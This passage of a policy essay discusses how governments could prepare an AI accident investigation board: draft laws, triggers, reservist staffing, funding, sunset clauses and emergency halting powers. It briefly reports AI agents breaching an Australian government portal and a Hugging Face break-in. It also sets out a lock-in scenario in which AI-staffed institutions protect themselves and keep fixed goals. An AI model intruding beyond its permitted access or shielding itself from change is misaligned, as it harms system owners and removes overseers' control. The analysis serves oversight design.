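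Chatham House sets three conditions for such a draft. Countries must settle its core in advance, including the main obligations and, in general terms, how to enforce them. The rest should come in modules that negotiators can fit to the crisis and amend later. Those who carry it out should be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms. The HFC amendment met the last condition especially well because it was added to the Montreal Protocol, which already had reporting rules and a fund for poorer countries.

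But there was no HFC emergency in 2016. The draft had been delayed until countries could agree on it, and negotiators changed it substantially. Richer countries had to start cutting in 2019, while most developing countries had until 2024 to stop their HFC use from growing, and a group including India and the Gulf states had until 2028.

The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 fits the argument better. Chatham House partly credits the International Atomic Energy Agency for the cooperation that followed, because the agency provided a place to negotiate. In 1984 and 1985, the agency had also published guidelines on reporting accidents and sending help. Countries turned these guidelines into two conventions within five months of the explosion.

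Under Chatham House's proposal, countries could agree on a draft now and leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they bring it into force. This makes drafting easier, but it leaves the most divisive questions for a crisis, when governments have the least time. Countries agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty thirty years ago, and it still has not come into force.

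### What a government needs on the first day

National governments can move much faster. The president announced an AI "Super Intelligence Force" in October, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members. By early December, the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Connecticut's pilot, which could show how such auditors behave, does not begin until October 2027, so a tested design was needed before one was available.

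Draft laws are no longer scarce. In July, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) had a draft that would give the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up an AI risk board. A September bill from Senator Ed Markey would create a body close to the invented accident board. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member body that would investigate hacks by AI agents, including near misses. It could subpoena witnesses and would not assign legal fault.

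These drafts lack testing, some of which would take little effort. For example, Markey's board would review hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and a reader who applied that wording to the Hugging Face break-in might well conclude that the board had no jurisdiction. The Senate would also have to confirm all five members, which can take months, so the law should name someone to run the board in the meantime.

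Even a well-drafted law needs people who know how to use it. Britain's Coronavirus Act, which grew out of the bill drafted after Exercise Cygnus, let police detain people who might be infectious. In May 2020 prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases charged under the act and found that all were wrongly charged. Police had used the power against people who showed no sign of infection.

The accident board could keep trained investigators on call. If it needs 15 in the first week and has 30 in reserve, each with a 60% chance of coming, the chance of getting 15 is about 90%. If ten of the 30 work for the company under investigation and have to stand aside, the chance falls to 13%. With 45 reservists, and no more than 11 from any one company, the chance would be about 98% after those exclusions. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but in a crisis that frightens every AI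 company, the reservists may all refuse at once.

The board also needs triggers, which are conditions written down in advance that start an investigation without anyone having to argue for it. One might be that an AI model entered a computer system without the owner's permission, but somebody has to report the intrusion. Johnson recounts that OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026 and that the company learned of this in August. According to the Australian prime minister, OpenAI told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. A trigger that relied on the company's report would have started the investigation more than two months late, so the board should also take reports from victims, employees and outside researchers.

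A sensitive trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose a country has 200 AI incidents a year, four of them severe, and the trigger catches 90% of the severe ones and 5% of the others. It would activate the board about 13 times a year, roughly ten of them for minor incidents. That is tolerable when a false alarm takes a few days of work. An order to switch off a model should have its own, much stricter trigger, because that many false alarms would be intolerable.

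A lack of funding can delay all the other preparations. In 1990 Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, but the board had no funding until 1998, according to its *CSB Fact Sheet*. Two days after it opened, an explosion at a Nevada factory killed four men. GAO's *Chemical Safety Board* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the board's first annual budget at $4 million.

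Finally, everyone has to know who can activate the board. In August 2026, two months after the Fable ban, five senators were still asking how the government judged whether a model threatened national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The accident board's chair should be able to open an investigation alone. The law that created the U.S. Chemical Safety Board forbids any other agency or executive official to direct its work, and the AI board's law could include the same clause.

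### Moving a private body into government

Watney suggests growing technical bodies outside government and having the government absorb them later. An outside body can start this month, pay market salaries and hire foreign experts, and a new president can't dismiss its staff. But only a government can compel a company to hand over its logs, so a private accident board might eventually have to move into government.

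In the United States, turning the non-profit into a government office would take a statute that creates the office, gives it powers and lets it hire the existing staff without the usual open competition. The government can't simply inherit logs that companies shared with the non-profit under confidentiality agreements, so each agreement should say from the start what happens to the logs if the non-profit becomes a government office. Journalists could then request some of the logs under freedom of information law, which has exemptions for trade secrets.

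When a government takes over a tested institution, the staff may not move with it. Private companies screened American airline passengers until the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which Congress gave a new federal agency a year to take over. The law required screeners to be citizens, and thousands of experienced people lost their jobs. An accident board that recruited from AI laboratories would have the same difficulty, because many of their researchers are foreign-born. If 15 of the board's 40 investigators were not citizens and ten others refused a pay cut, the government would get only 15 of them.

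The companies would also have to accept the change, at least until the new powers took effect. A change of employer can undo a success, as it did with Kenya's contract teachers, so government officials should lead a few of the body's investigations each year before it moves.

It could also stay private and take on a legal role. US law, for example, requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit. This avoids the upheaval of a transfer, but some legal limits on government can still apply. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the centre counted as a government body under the constitutional rules on searches.

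### Trials that outlive their purpose

Once a trial has an office, a budget and grateful clients, it is easier to let it continue than to decide whether it should, but a sunset clause forces that decision. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one possible use, a federal bill that would have overridden state AI laws for only three years. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill does not override stronger state laws.

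Even with a closing date, lawmakers can renew a programme without looking at it closely. Congress set sixteen of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. A closing date also gives companies a reason to stall. A company that can fight a demand for its logs in court for 14 months has little to fear from a two-year board, because by then the board will have little time left and its best investigators will be looking for new jobs. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring a published evaluation six months before the renewal vote and by letting the board finish any case it has already opened.

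A sunset clause does not stop a government from closing a good body early. Markey's bill would give members five-year terms, but these may offer less protection than they once did. A reader's comment under Bullock's essay notes a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

### Designs that the industry paid for

AI companies have the money, the computers and the models, so they will pay for many of the trials. Their influence may be hardest to see in what the organisers never test. For example, a company might fund an accident board that tries out interview methods and report formats but never tests the power to seize logs. Legislators who wanted a tested design in a crisis would then find only one without that power. The result would be much like the industry-written rules that Watney fears, although better evidence would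 support it.

The obvious safeguard is separate funding, from taxes or from a levy that every large developer pays into a common pool, but an industry can lobby against a public budget too. International Business Times reports that chemical companies have pressed the government for years to defund the Chemical Safety Board. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had already moved to abolish the board when a storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, in May 2026.

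Even with separate funding, the companies would still control access. Johnson notes that they set the scope, terms and timing of outside evaluators' work for them. Organisers could let a critic of the industry choose one power that the trial must test, and publish every change to the charter with the name of whoever asked for it.

### Emergency powers after the emergency

Emergency powers tend to stay in place because ending them takes effort and carries some political risk. American presidents have kept a national emergency over Iran in force since 1979. Congress can end it only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto.

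Some bills before Congress contain such powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. During that time, the government could halt a model without most of the system meant to show whether it should.

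Chatham House wants courts and strict transparency rules to limit such powers. The legislature can also review them, for example by letting each order lapse after 14 days unless legislators vote to continue it. A quick vote is a poor check if members know only what the government tells them. In August 2026, 28 members of Congress had to write to OpenAI to ask for logs it had not released (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). A new caucus, founded by 26 of the House's 435 members, plans to have experts brief lawmakers soon after an AI security incident (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

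Members also need to vote on each power separately. Parliament reviewed the Coronavirus Act every six months, but the House of Commons had to keep or reject all the temporary powers together, so members could not vote against one without voting against the rest.

Even a well-informed review may not lead to action. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on that board's results and unanswered questions. A year later, Congress had still not established the board in law, and the president dismissed all its members.

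### Keeping a rival alive

The first design adopted has a large advantage over any later one, because staff learn its forms, companies build software around its rules and courts interpret its powers. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain possible, and argues that advanced AI could make it much more severe. Human institutions drift as people retire and their successors think differently. An institution with AI staff could instead copy them exactly, compare them with their original versions and reset any that changed. If it were powerful enough to protect itself, it might keep its initial goals for millions of years. The essay claims this is feasible but doesn't say how likely it is.

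An accident board is very different from that, but drift can be useful when the original design is poor. If the board uses AI systems to sort reports, people should be able to change the systems' instructions without the systems' agreement, and should review those instructions on a fixed date.

A government can also keep a rival design in use by sending it a random tenth of the cases. If there were 60 cases a year, the rival would get six, which would keep a small team in practice and give the main board's critics an alternative to cite, but would be far too few to show which design is better. The rival also looks like waste in a good year, so it is the first thing a finance ministry will cut.

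### A readiness checklist for the accident board

Someone outside the board should run these checks twice a year and publish the failures. If there isn't enough money for everything, the acting chair, the reporting line and access to logs should be funded first. A government can find more investigators in the second week of a crisis, but by then a company may have deleted the evidence.

| Item | What the board should have | How to check it |
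|---|---|---|
| Legal text | A short bill, with technical definitions in a separate list that officials can update | Apply it to the ten worst incidents of the past year |
| Authority | An acting chair and two deputies who can start before confirmation | Telephone all three on a Sunday |
| Trigger | Written conditions, and reports from victims and employees as well as companies | Send in a test report and time the response |
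| Evidence | A right to logs within a day, and a named judge to rule on objections | Ask each company for a harmless log |
| Staff | 45 trained reservists, with no more than 11 from one company | Call them up without warning |
| Money | Three months' costs in an account the chair can use at once | Buy computing time the same day |
| Memory | A manual and case notes that newcomers can follow | Give new staff an old case to repeat |
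| Move into government | Transfer clauses in every agreement, and authority to hire existing staff | Ask the staff anonymously who would go |
| Closing date | An evaluation six months before a vote on renewal | Confirm that an evaluator has the data |
| Funding | A common pool, and a public record of changes to the charter | Look for powers that no trial has tested |
| Limits | No power to halt models, and demands for records that lapse after 90 days | Count the demands still open after that |
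| Rival | A second team with a different charter and a tenth of the cases | Check that its budget survived the last round of cuts |
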